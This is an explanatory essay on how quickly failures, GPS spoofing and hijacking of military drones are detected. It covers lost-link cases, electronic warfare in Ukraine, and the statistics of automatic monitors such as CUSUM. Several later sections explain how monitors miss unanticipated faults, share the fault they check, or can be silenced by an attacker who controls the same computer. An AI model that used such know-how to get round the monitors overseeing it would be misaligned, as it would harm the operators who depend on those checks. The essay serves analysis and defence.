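Some losses are never explained. An attack drone destroys its own records when it explodes, and if it comes down on enemy territory, the enemy has the wreckage and may have reasons to mislead. The launch crew can't easily tell whether defenders shot the drone down, it lost its way, or its engine failed.

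### Lost link turns a watched drone into an unwatched one

When a remotely operated drone loses its link, the operator usually knows within seconds. The drone then follows stored instructions, such as to fly home, and the operator has to assume it is doing so. If those instructions fail too, the operator, who is already expecting silence, sees no change on the screen.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in Maryland when ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another ground control station, regained control and brought it back. By then it had flown about 23 miles and was about 40 miles from the capital. The Navy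 blamed a "software anomaly", while The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed.

CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports about 20 minutes without communication, and Security Magazine reports half an hour. Both figures measure how long the link was down, not how soon anyone realised that the helicopter had turned the wrong way. Its operators could not have learned that from the helicopter itself, but they had outside help, because the airspace around Washington is among the most closely watched in the world. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that the new course alerted the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and CBS News reports that the civil aviation authority was monitoring the flight. Over an empty ocean, the first sign of trouble would have been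 the helicopter's failure to return.

The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and the Navy said nothing similar had happened before. A flaw in lost-link software can stay hidden for a long time because the software runs only when the link fails.

The Fire Scout was recoverable. But in September 2009 the US Air Force had to bring down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers over Afghanistan, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010).

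An opponent can also exploit stored instructions that work correctly. A Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026) that some Russian drones carry on when jammed, while others turn back to where they last had a stable signal. By switching the jamming on and off, his unit can keep the second type circling until it runs out of fuel.

### What happened to the RQ-170?

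Iran's account of capturing a CIA RQ-170 drone in December 2011 also begins with a lost link. According to GPS World, an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the link to the operators, which made the drone switch to an autopilot mode that used GPS to fly back to its base in Afghanistan. False coordinates then supposedly led it to land in Iran. The captured drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage.

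If this is true, the false signals began only after the operators had lost contact, so even an attentive operator would have missed them. But GPS World calls the claim "highly questionable". The drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. Some experts have suggested that jamming those signals might have made the drone fall back on civilian ones, but that would have happened only if its designers had programmed it to.

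The philosopher Klincewicz (2015) writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* that nobody knows what happened to the drone, and lists deliberate hacking as one possibility. A malfunction is another. Either way, the operators would have seen much the same thing: a broken link and a drone that didn't return. The drone's records might show which it was, but they are in Iran.

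### How many drones go astray over Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine offers far more cases. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to a count by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua cited in *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that most drones and missiles follow a preset route, speed and altitude. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* says the early Geran-2 navigated by satellite signals and its own motion sensors, had no camera, and became vulnerable as Ukrainian jamming and spoofing improved.

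A Ukrainian system called Lima interferes with GPS over Kyiv. During air raid alerts, residents' phones sometimes place them in Lima, Peru. The residents know at once that the position is wrong, but a drone without a camera has little to check a false GPS position against except its own estimate of how far it has flown.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, estimates that electronic interference diverted about 40% of the Russian drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026, according to *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026). This is the most direct figure for diversions, but Beskrestnov works for one side in the war, and his estimate covers one heavily defended city.

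National figures do not count diverted drones separately. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, counts 54,538 launches in 2025, 7,263 hits and 47,275 interceptions. In every month, the interceptions equal the launches minus the hits. The interception figure must therefore include every drone that failed to hit anything, whether a missile destroyed it, a false signal diverted it or its engine stopped. Ukraine's air force also combines the drones it shot down and those it "suppressed" into one number. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) cites a combined total of 417 out of 466 drones launched in one night in December 2025, and reports that spoofing tricks some of them into landing.

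Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reports that Ukraine did not intercept 722 drones in April 2026, but only 595 targets were hit. In March the numbers were 671 and 515. Two drones hitting the same target could explain some of the difference, and some drones could have come down in fields for reasons nobody recorded.

Russia can use such totals to detect a change without watching any single drone. Suppose that 15% of its drones normally hit something and that a batch of 100 achieves only three hits. If each drone's chance is independent of the others, a result that bad would happen by luck about once in 10,000 batches, so Russia would know that something had changed. It would not know whether the cause was spoofing, better air defence or faulty engines. It would also need a dependable count of hits on territory it doesn't control.

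### Did Russia add cameras and links to notice interference?

In late 2024, Russia began fitting some Shahed-type drones with cameras and radio modems. In a mesh network, the drones relay signals for one another, so an operator in Russia can steer one that is far beyond direct radio range. An operator with live video could compare it with the map to look for signs of spoofing, as the Duke volunteers did.

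Most accounts give a different purpose. The Air Force spokesman described operators steering drones onto cars and mobile air-defence teams. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) also lists moving trains and the most vulnerable point of an electrical substation as targets. A preset coordinate won't work against a moving train, so these drones need either a person or software that can recognise a target.

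The way the modems work also suggests that targeting was the priority. According to Euromaidan Press, some may switch on only at a set point near the target, which leaves the drone unwatched for most of its flight. A drone diverted by false signals might never reach that point, or might switch on its modem over the wrong place. In the second case, the operator could notice the error from the video, but only after hours of drift, and less easily at night, when Russia launches many of its attacks.

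Interference did play a part. Defence24's *The transformation of the Geran-2 strike drones into a network-centred combat system* lists both resistance to electronic warfare and real-time control as aims. Dima also describes Russia's move to radio control as an answer to Ukrainian jamming. An operator who steers by camera can ignore a bad GPS position without first working out whether someone falsified it. For guided glide bombs, Russia chose a remedy that doesn't use an operator. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) attributes their improved accuracy to antennas with 16 elements instead of four, which are better at separating real satellite signals from interference.

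Adevărul reports that in 2025 Russia tested rear-facing cameras on drones so that operators could see whether a Ukrainian interceptor was chasing the drone. The threat in that case was the interceptor, not a false signal.

The share of launched drones that hit something rose from 3.4% in January 2025 to 17.3% in December. Anokhin's reasons for the rise include the cameras and modems, better antennas, and targets closer to the front. His figures can't separate these effects or show whether any operator noticed spoofing sooner.

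The links soon became targets. Beskrestnov says that when Ukraine jams the radio control, the drones don't necessarily crash but fly around the Kyiv area searching for a signal, which gives air defences more time. Russia then changed the drones again so that they continue without a signal, using their last good GPS position and their own sensors. Some of these drones went from being unwatched to being watched, then back to being unwatched, in little more than two years.

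### Does autonomy make a compromise worse?

Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes, like Scharre, that identical weapons share their software flaws, whether or not they are autonomous. She argues that such a flaw "might go unnoticed for longer periods" in a more autonomous weapon, because the operators are further away in space and time and less able to interact with the weapon. If the weapon stays out for long periods without communication, an adversary has more time to find and exploit the flaw, and the owners may be unable to repair the weapon or call it back.

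She adds that surprise becomes a less reliable warning sign, as when the drone that plans its own route turns suddenly. Her example is a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016, which no expert had imagined.

Vignard's argument is plausible, but her evidence for the delay is weak. She cites Heartbleed, a flaw that existed in many of the world's computers for almost two and a half years before anyone found it, and an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average. These figures measure how long a weakness existed, not how long an attack or a fault went unnoticed. Many of the computers with Heartbleed also had human administrators, so the case is little help in showing what happens when people are further away.

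Klincewicz argues that autonomous weapons are more likely than any other military system to be hijacked. A lawful autonomous weapon, he reasons, would need to recognise its surroundings and pick out the few facts that matter from countless others, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Software that can do this will be enormously complex, and complex software has more bugs, some of which let attackers in.

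Complexity is not unique to autonomous weapons. The F-35 has a pilot on board, and its software is enormously complex. Simple weapons that make no choices of their own can also be diverted, as Ukraine learned to do with the early Geran-2.

Klincewicz considers cutting off all communication with the weapon. He says this would make it difficult, if not impossible, to hijack, but would also make it useful only in predictable surroundings such as open desert or water. He concedes in a note that the GPS receiver would remain a way in. The weapon could also no longer report its own faults. But the war in Ukraine shows the risk of keeping communication open. The officer who spoke to The Kyiv Independent said that his unit had posed as the operator and sent Russian drones false commands, which works only on a drone that accepts commands.

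Klincewicz also acknowledges that he assumes, without proof, that a hacked weapon would do more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war. Scharre's earlier point that nobody may be in a position to stop a failing autonomous weapon or its copies is the better-supported part of the case.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones at a time, and each has a 1% chance of failing independently of the others. On average the force loses one drone per mission, and it soon learns the failure rate. Now suppose the drones fail only because of a shared flaw, which some condition triggers in all of them on 1% of missions. The average loss is still one drone per mission, but the force will typically fly dozens of missions without losing any and then lose all 100 at once. The eight F-22s that crossed the International Date Line in 2007 are a small real example of a shared flaw.

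Without live reports, the number of drones already committed when the first result arrives is:

launches per hour × hours of flight

Russia launched about 166 drones a day in December 2025, or roughly seven an hour. If each flight lasted almost five hours, about 34 drones would be in the air before anyone could learn how the first had performed. The number can be much higher because Russia launches drones in waves, including one of 653 on the night of 5 December. A new flaw in the navigation software could affect most of a wave before the first drone was due at its target.

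A shared service can fail in the same way. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) says the block reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. In that case, at least, the users would have noticed immediately.

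Identical copies can also speed up detection if somebody is watching some of them. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of noticing the same flaw, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. One report is then enough to protect the other copies. Security Magazine's *When Drones Go Crazy!* (2010) reports that the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts after one strayed towards Washington, and developed a software fix. Giving weapons different software would limit the spread of any one flaw but would also, Vignard points out, make it harder to test whether the weapons work together.

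### An AI model can be wrong without an error message

Unlike a program that crashes, an image classifier that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher leaves no sign that something went wrong, because it has still turned a picture into a label, as its designers built it to do.

Many classifiers give each possible label a score *z* and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

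A model whose only labels are "launcher", "tank" and "truck" has no correct label for a bus. If a picture of a bus scores 6, 1 and 0 on those labels, the shares are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, and the model reports a launcher with 99% confidence. That figure means only that "launcher" fitted much better than "tank" or "truck". A rule that sends cases below, for example, 90% confidence to a person would not send this one.

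An adversary can cause such errors on purpose. Vignard describes pictures changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model assigns them to another class. The title of *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) alludes to a well-known laboratory result of this kind. It is also hard to trace afterwards why a large neural network assigned a particular label.

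People make confident mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But a crew can later say what they saw and why they fired. If an autonomous weapon destroys itself and the wrong vehicle, its owners may record a successful strike. They then learn of the error only if someone on the ground reports what the target was.

Some Geran drones already have a limited form of this problem. A pilot selects a target through the camera, and software can guide the drone to it even if jamming cuts the link. If the software locks on to something else after the link is cut, no operator is watching to notice the mistake.

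### Drone boats that failed in front of witnesses

People were nearby when autonomous boats malfunctioned during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. The boats came from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that, as officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, another rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and riding up over the drifting one, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

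A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel, which suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

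In the collision, officials had already noticed the stall but ran out of time while working on a fix. In the towing accident, the first sign of the fault was the accident itself. Neither case gives a detection delay for an unwatched boat, since the Navy had people and cameras on the spot. If the first boat had stalled alone in mid-ocean, its owners would not have known until an expected report failed to arrive.

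## Can automatic monitors notice sooner than people?

If an uncrewed boat stalls in mid-ocean, nobody is on board to hear the engine stop, but a program on the boat could compare the engine's speed with the speed that the controls demand. Unlike a person, the program doesn't get tired, divide its attention among several boats, or check less often after three years of good service. It can repeat the comparison many times a second. In PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, the software that estimates position, speed and attitude runs 250 times a second, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025).

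The most serious objection to the idea that detection delay grows as people leave is that automatic monitors can notice faults sooner than people. If a monitor catches a fault within a second, the delay is at most a second whether or not anybody is watching. On this view, militaries should depend less on operators precisely because operators lose attention and trust reliable machines too much.

### How a monitor checks a GPS position

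A typical monitor predicts what a sensor should read if nothing is wrong, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Any single difference may be noise, so the monitor adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, describe such a monitor for a drone that has a GPS receiver and an inertial unit, which measures the drone's own movements. The software starts from its last estimate of the position, adds the effect of the latest control commands and so predicts the next GPS reading. It squares the difference between prediction and reading and scales it by the usual size of the errors, so that 10 metres counts for more when errors are normally 2 metres than when they are normally 8. Then it updates a score:

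new score = *d* × old score + scaled squared difference

The factor *d* lies between 0 and 1 and gives older readings less weight. If *d* is 0.9 and the receiver reports a position in three dimensions, ordinary noise adds 3 points per reading on average and keeps the score around 30. With a common significance level of 5%, the alarm sounds when the score reaches about 78.

This is a sensor cross-check. At every reading, it automatically does what the Duke volunteers did when they compared the camera picture with the map.

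### The CUSUM rule

Wan and colleagues call their detector a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The original CUSUM rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, stops the total from falling below zero instead of letting old evidence fade.

Suppose a monitor receives one position reading each second and has to detect a sudden, lasting shift of 5 metres to the east. The readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Each second, the monitor takes the reading's eastward deviation from the predicted position, subtracts 2.5 metres and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total becomes negative. If the first five deviations are 3, −4, 6, 8 and 5 metres, the successive totals are 0.5, 0, 3.5, 9 and 11.5 metres. The monitor can keep a second total to detect shifts to the west.

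Without a fault, the deviations average zero, so the total tends to fall by 2.5 metres with each reading and stays near its minimum of zero. After the shift, the deviations average 5 metres, so the total rises by about 2.5 metres a second. If the threshold is 60 metres, the total reaches it after about 24 seconds.

The 2.5 metres is half the shift that the monitor is meant to find. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that this choice gives the shortest delay for a shift of that size among all monitors with the same false alarm rate. Subtracting less makes the monitor better at finding small shifts but slower to react to large ones.

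The rule also works for errors that are not normally distributed. The monitor then adds up the readings' log-likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is with the fault than without it. In the example, this gives the same total in different units, and the threshold of 60 metres becomes 12.

### How fast can a monitor be?

A lower threshold triggers the alarm sooner but also makes the monitor "trigger-happy", as *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) puts it. In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, worked out the best possible compromise between fast detection and few false alarms. Much of his early work on the problem came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

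Lorden considered every monitor whose false alarms are at least *g* readings apart on average. He measured each by its worst-case mean delay, in which the change arrives at the worst moment and follows the least helpful readings. When false alarms are rare, the smallest delay that any monitor can achieve is about:

log(*g*) ÷ *I*

Here log is the natural logarithm and *I* is the average evidence that one reading gives about the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains that to keep false alarms that rare, a monitor has to collect log(*g*) units of evidence before it stops, and each reading supplies *I* units. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, by Lorden's measure, no rule beats CUSUM at any false alarm rate.

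For normally distributed errors, *I* is the square of the shift divided by twice the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the monitor may raise one false alarm every 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days, so that log(*g*) is 13.8:

- For a 5-metre shift, *I* is 0.5 and the formula gives 28 seconds.
- For a half-metre shift, *I* is 0.005 and the formula gives 46 minutes.

This formula implies that a change ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long to detect, but it is a first approximation and overstates the delay here, especially for the small shift. A threshold of 13.8 would make false alarms rarer than the example requires, so the monitor can use about 12 for the large shift and 8.4 for the small one. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives more exact formulas. They lead to delays of about 24 seconds for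 the large shift and 25 minutes for the small one, which is about 60 times as long.

The same calculation for other false alarm rates gives:

| One false alarm every | Mean delay for a 5-metre shift | Mean delay for a half-metre shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 13 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 11.6 days | 24 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Year | 31 seconds | 37 minutes |

Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from one an hour to one a year removes more than 99.9% of them and adds only 18 seconds to the delay in detecting the larger shift. An aircraft with 100 such monitors, each set to one false alarm in 11.6 days, would together have one every 2.8 hours. Making each monitor's false alarms a hundred times rarer would add about nine seconds to the delay. In theory, then, a monitor can be fast without sounding so often that operators stop responding.

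If a spoofer moves the reported position gradually, the error grows and evidence accumulates faster and faster. With the same noise and a threshold of 13.8, a monitor tuned to the actual rate of drift would detect an error growing at 5 metres a second after about 4 seconds, and one growing at half a metre a second after about 20 seconds. In the earlier example, an operator who checked four drones in turn took 2.5 minutes and 11.5 minutes to detect the same two drifts.

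This comparison favours the monitor, because it assumes a second source of position that the attacker can't influence and that doesn't drift. It also assumes that the designers know how fast the error will grow. That assumption matters less, because Lorden showed that a monitor can test for changes of many sizes at once and still approach the limit for each, although this takes more computing.

### Why 250 checks a second may not help much

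The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real GPS errors often persist. If each error lasts about a minute, sixty readings in that minute contain little more information than one. The monitor would then need closer to 24 minutes than 24 seconds to find the 5-metre shift, and checking 250 times a second would barely shorten that time. If a sensor's errors are independent, 24 readings at that rate would take about a tenth of a second.

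Persistent errors also cause false alarms, because a monitor that counts sixty copies of one error as sixty separate pieces of evidence will soon pass its threshold. Designers can correct for this if they know how long errors last. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) simulates groups of drones that compare their satellite signals, and examines the false alarm rate when the assumed duration is half or twice the true one. A false alarm rate that has been calculated but not measured is somewhat suspect.

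The best rule also depends on which delay designers want to minimise. Lorden's measure concerns the worst case. When a military drone may fly for years, with many false alarms, before its first real attack, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule gives the shortest average delay. This rule adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the fault instead of using only the best-supported one. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko tried both rules on real financial data. Both performed well, and a version of Shiryaev–Roberts did slightly better.

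### A failed rotor, diagnosed in a fifth of a second

The clearest measured advantage for monitors concerns component failures. A drone with four rotors starts to tip and spin as soon as one of them fails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built a health monitor that runs 200 times a second on such a drone and uses three separate checks:

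- For a failed motor, it compares the speed that the motor reports with the speed that the controller ordered. If the motor turns at a fifth of the ordered speed or less, the monitor declares it failed.
- A lost propeller needs a different check, because the motor still turns. The monitor calculates how much lift the rotors should produce at their current speeds, then compares this with how the drone actually moves. It declares a failure when the missing lift at one rotor exceeds 80% of that rotor's maximum.
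- During take-off the drone is too close to the ground to wait for either calculation. Since it should rise straight up, the monitor treats a strong sideways or tilting acceleration as a failure.

In simulation, the monitor diagnosed a lost propeller in 0.184 seconds, a stopped motor in 0.028 seconds and a failure at take-off in 0.020 seconds. An older method took 0.19 to 0.253 seconds in the same tests. If the drone had been sending video through a satellite, the monitor would have finished before the first picture of the failed propeller reached the operator.

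Delays of tenths of a second seem to have mattered. Both methods detected every failure, but after the simulated loss of a propeller in flight, 90% of the drones with the new monitor flew on successfully, compared with 60% of those with the older method. When motors stopped, the figures were 100% and 70%. At take-off, the drones with the older method crashed. A person who is waiting for a signal and only has to press a button typically needs about a fifth of a second, so no operator could have replaced the monitor.

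Neither method raised a false alarm or missed a failure in the flight tests, but each group had only 20 simulated flights, and a monitor that missed 14% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20. Zhou and colleagues also flew a real drone with a failed rotor through cluttered rooms and a forest, so their system can work outside a simulator. They say the monitor can detect partial losses of thrust that last long enough or recur often enough, but may miss very subtle or very brief faults.

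A rotor failure is also easy to detect, because it is sudden and large and the drone's sensors measure its effects directly. It resembles the 5-metre shift more than the half-metre one.

### Few tests of spoofing detectors report a delay

Published results on spoofing more often show whether a detector recognised an attack than how soon it did. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) compares several methods on two simulated attacks, scoring them from 0 to 1. One established machine-learning method scored 0.83 to 0.85 overall on the first attack and 0.72 to 0.74 on the second. The paper's own method did better on most measures. However, these scores are the same whether a detector catches an attack at once or just before the recording ends.

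Tests on real aircraft tend to be short. For *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026), researchers flew a drone they had built in five scenarios, with ten flights in each. One scenario was ordinary flight. In others, they altered the GPS data mid-flight, replayed sensor data and commands recorded on a different mission, or sent the drone false coordinates and waypoints. The 50 flights lasted 100 to 120 minutes in total.

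Flights like these can show that an attack leaves traces in the data, but they are too short to establish that false alarms are rare. If all five scenarios took equally long, the ordinary flights lasted little more than 20 minutes in total. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms come no more than once every 11.6 days, a team would need about 35 days of flying without a false alarm.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes the same difficulty for detectors that use machine learning. These detectors show promise against stealthy spoofing, but researchers lack training data that covers the variety of possible attacks, small drones have little spare computing power, and a detector's performance is hard to check in real flight.

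No direct comparison of people and monitors has settled the question either. Durieux and colleagues note that researchers have studied many technical ways to detect spoofing but have largely neglected the person at the controls. No one ran an automatic detector on the simulated flights that their student pilots flew.

### What civil aviation requires

Civil aviation sets a limit on detection delay. Many aircraft GPS receivers contain a monitor called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out four unknowns, its position in three dimensions and the exact time. A fifth satellite provides a check, because all five measured distances should fit a single position and usually don't if one satellite sends a bad signal. With a sixth, the receiver can often identify the bad satellite and ignore it.

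The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) specify how large a position error may become before the crew must receive a warning, which is the alert limit. They also specify the time to alert, the longest time that may pass between the error exceeding this limit and the warning:

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 kilometres | 5 minutes |
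| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 metres | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 metres | 6 seconds |

ICAO also limits how often the system may fail to give a timely warning. En route, the probability must be no more than one in ten million per hour. RAIM alone can't meet the requirements for precision approaches, so aircraft making them rely on extra monitoring stations on the ground.

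The time to alert is shorter than the detection delay because it is measured from when the error passes the limit, not from when the fault begins. If a position drifts by 5 metres a second during an approach without vertical guidance, it takes 111 seconds to reach the 556-metre limit. The warning may come up to ten seconds later, so the error could grow for two minutes before the crew is warned, and the equipment would still meet the standard. At half a metre a second, the warning could take almost 19 minutes. Aviation authorities accept this because they care about errors large enough to endanger the aircraft.

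These requirements are weaker evidence about hijacked or spoofed military aircraft. The treaty behind ICAO's standards covers only civil aircraft, and designers built RAIM to detect faulty satellites rather than enemy deception. The receiver checks whether the signals agree with one another, but a set of false signals can agree perfectly. To detect false signals that agree, the aircraft needs to compare them with something other than GPS.

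### Faults that the designers left out

A monitor detects the kinds of fault its designers specified. Zhou and colleagues' monitor compares a rotor's behavior with the controller's commands. It would have found nothing wrong with the Reaper that crashed in Nevada, because the aircraft correctly followed its faulty throttle settings.

*A Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring* (Keshavarz, Shamsoshoara and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to cover hijacking more generally. The method's developers recorded statistics from normal flights and treated any flight that differed enough from them as suspicious. In tests on 20 simulated hijackings and 50 safe flights, the monitor caught all the obvious hijackings. It missed some unstable flights that resembled normal flights in wind, because widening the definition of normal to include windy days had made it less sensitive.

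Even a well-understood kind of fault can differ from the version programmed into the monitor. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko cite experiments in which a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor set up for the wrong change became much slower. Lorden's formula assumes a change of fixed size. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) reworks it for changes that become fainter as the limit on false alarms gets stricter, which is closer to how an opponent who wants to stay hidden would act.

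A few missed faults can account for most of the average delay. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of faults in one second. The other 5% begin at a random moment in a five-hour flight, and nobody notices them until the drone returns, which takes 2.5 hours on average. The mean delay is then about seven and a half minutes. If an operator finds the remaining faults in ten minutes on average, the mean falls to 31 seconds. The median delay is one second in both cases. Making the monitor ten times faster would hardly change either mean, but raising its coverage from 95% to 99% would cut the mean without an operator to about a minute and a half.

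A crewed aircraft can carry the same monitor as a drone, so the monitor's speed doesn't show that removing the crew makes detection faster. It shows that removing the crew need not delay detection of the faults the monitor covers. Removing the crew would delay detection of other faults only if the crew would have noticed them, and the officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice theirs.

### When the monitor shares the fault

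The Royal Majesty's cross-check failed because both positions it compared relied on the same compass and speed readings. A comparison adds information only if the same fault can't corrupt both sources.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) shows a similar weakness in software simulations of a drone. An attacker altered the sensor data while a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous commands, was running. All four kinds of attack made the drone fly worse, and some pushed it outside its safety limits. The filter used the altered data to assess danger. A second version, designed for corrupted sensors, brought the drone back within its limits once the experimenters switched it on. Because they chose when to switch it on, the test doesn't measure how long a detector would have taken to detect the attack.

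The monitor can also share a computer with the system it checks, so an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to silence the monitor too. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) addresses this with seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs strictly apart. The software that handles radio messages runs separately from the flight controls, so a break-in through the radio doesn't automatically reach them. Another component looks for stealthy attacks. The evaluation covered how much this design slows messages and how much memory it uses, which matters on a small drone, but these figures don't show how quickly it detects an attack.

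The monitor can also be outside the aircraft. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a ground station that compared three neighbouring drones on energy use, completed tasks and distance from the planned path. Wind affects all three in much the same way, so a drone that differs from the other two is probably under attack. The comparison can distinguish bad weather from an attack, which is difficult when monitoring a single drone.

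The ground station made this comparison every four minutes, so the average delay between a fault and the next check would be two minutes, longer than the student pilots needed to respond. More frequent checks would help, but the link limits how often the ground station can receive new data. In the PX4 setup described in *Stability-Drift Early Warning*, the drone sends position and speed estimates 50 times a second, a fifth of the rate at which its onboard software produces them.

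A ground station also depends on the information it receives. Keshavarz and colleagues warn that a drone under attack may send false reports about its tasks, and suggest that the station judge from results where it can, for example by checking whether pictures of the whole survey area have arrived. Their method still takes the drones' locations from GPS. It also assumes that only one drone in each group is under attack at a time, but interference like that over Kyiv can affect every drone in the area, and a shared software flaw can affect every drone running that software.

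Keshavarz and colleagues reject one alternative, in which a monitor rates each drone on its long-term record and raises an alarm only when the rating has fallen far enough. They reject it because a drone with an excellent record can misbehave for some time before the alarm is raised, a problem similar to automation complacency.

### An alarm that reaches nobody

On the Royal Majesty and in some of GAO's tests, a monitor detected the problem but the people on duty didn't learn of it. On a drone without a communications link, an alarm can reach only other software. Zhou and colleagues connected their monitor directly to the flight controls, which stop using the failed rotor and limit the drone's acceleration. Even so, the drone needed almost three seconds to steady itself after losing a propeller, and it kept spinning at nearly two turns a second.

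When Wan and colleagues' detector raises a spoofing alarm, the drone faces a harder problem, because it stops using GPS and navigates by its inertial unit, whose small errors add up. If the unit misjudged acceleration by a hundredth of a metre per second squared (an invented figure), the position would be wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by about 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone has to leave the range of the false signals within the "escape time", Wan and colleagues' term for the period in which the error probably stays tolerable.

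## What helps the remaining operators notice sooner?

An automatic monitor covers only the faults its designers anticipated, so operators have to find the others without an alert. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, where operators supervised an unmanned ground vehicle with the help of Sentinel, the attack detector from Gay's earlier work. When no alert came, the operators grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely, with 17.2% of responses rated less desirable and 21.9% showing over-reliance on the automation. When Sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

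Most proposals for helping operators therefore try to make them look before an alarm sounds, or to make what they see easier to interpret.

### Computing when to compare the camera with the map

The simplest remedy is to tell the operator when to check. The checks could follow a fixed timetable, but they work better in some places than in others. The camera picture may look right over farmland even if the drone is two kilometres off course, but the operator would probably see the mismatch over an unusual road junction. Elfar and colleagues therefore compute the drone's route and the times of the checks together, by modelling the flight as a game.

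Elfar and colleagues divide the map into squares. At each step the drone moves in one of eight compass directions, and the attacker can divert the move by one direction at most. A drone meant to go north may go north-west, north or north-east. The researchers leave larger diversions to automatic monitors.

How likely the operator's check is to succeed depends on how different the true and reported positions look. To estimate this difference, the researchers surveyed people, asking each participant to rate the visual similarity of 100 pairs of places from 1 to 5. They then trained a machine-learning program to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks.

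The drone's software doesn't know where the attacker has pushed the drone, so a plan that depended on the attacker's actual moves would be useless. The calculation avoids this by changing the order of play:

1. The drone makes several moves, and the software updates only the position that the drone reports.
2. When a check is due, the software works through everything the attacker could have done during those moves.
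3. If the check succeeds, the software corrects the reported position and a new round starts from there.
4. If the check fails, the attacker's moves stay hidden and the drone continues with the wrong position.

A standard program for analysing games against an attacker looks for the route and check times that give the best chance of a successful check without entering a known hazard zone, whatever the attacker does. A cap on the number of checks limits the operator's workload.

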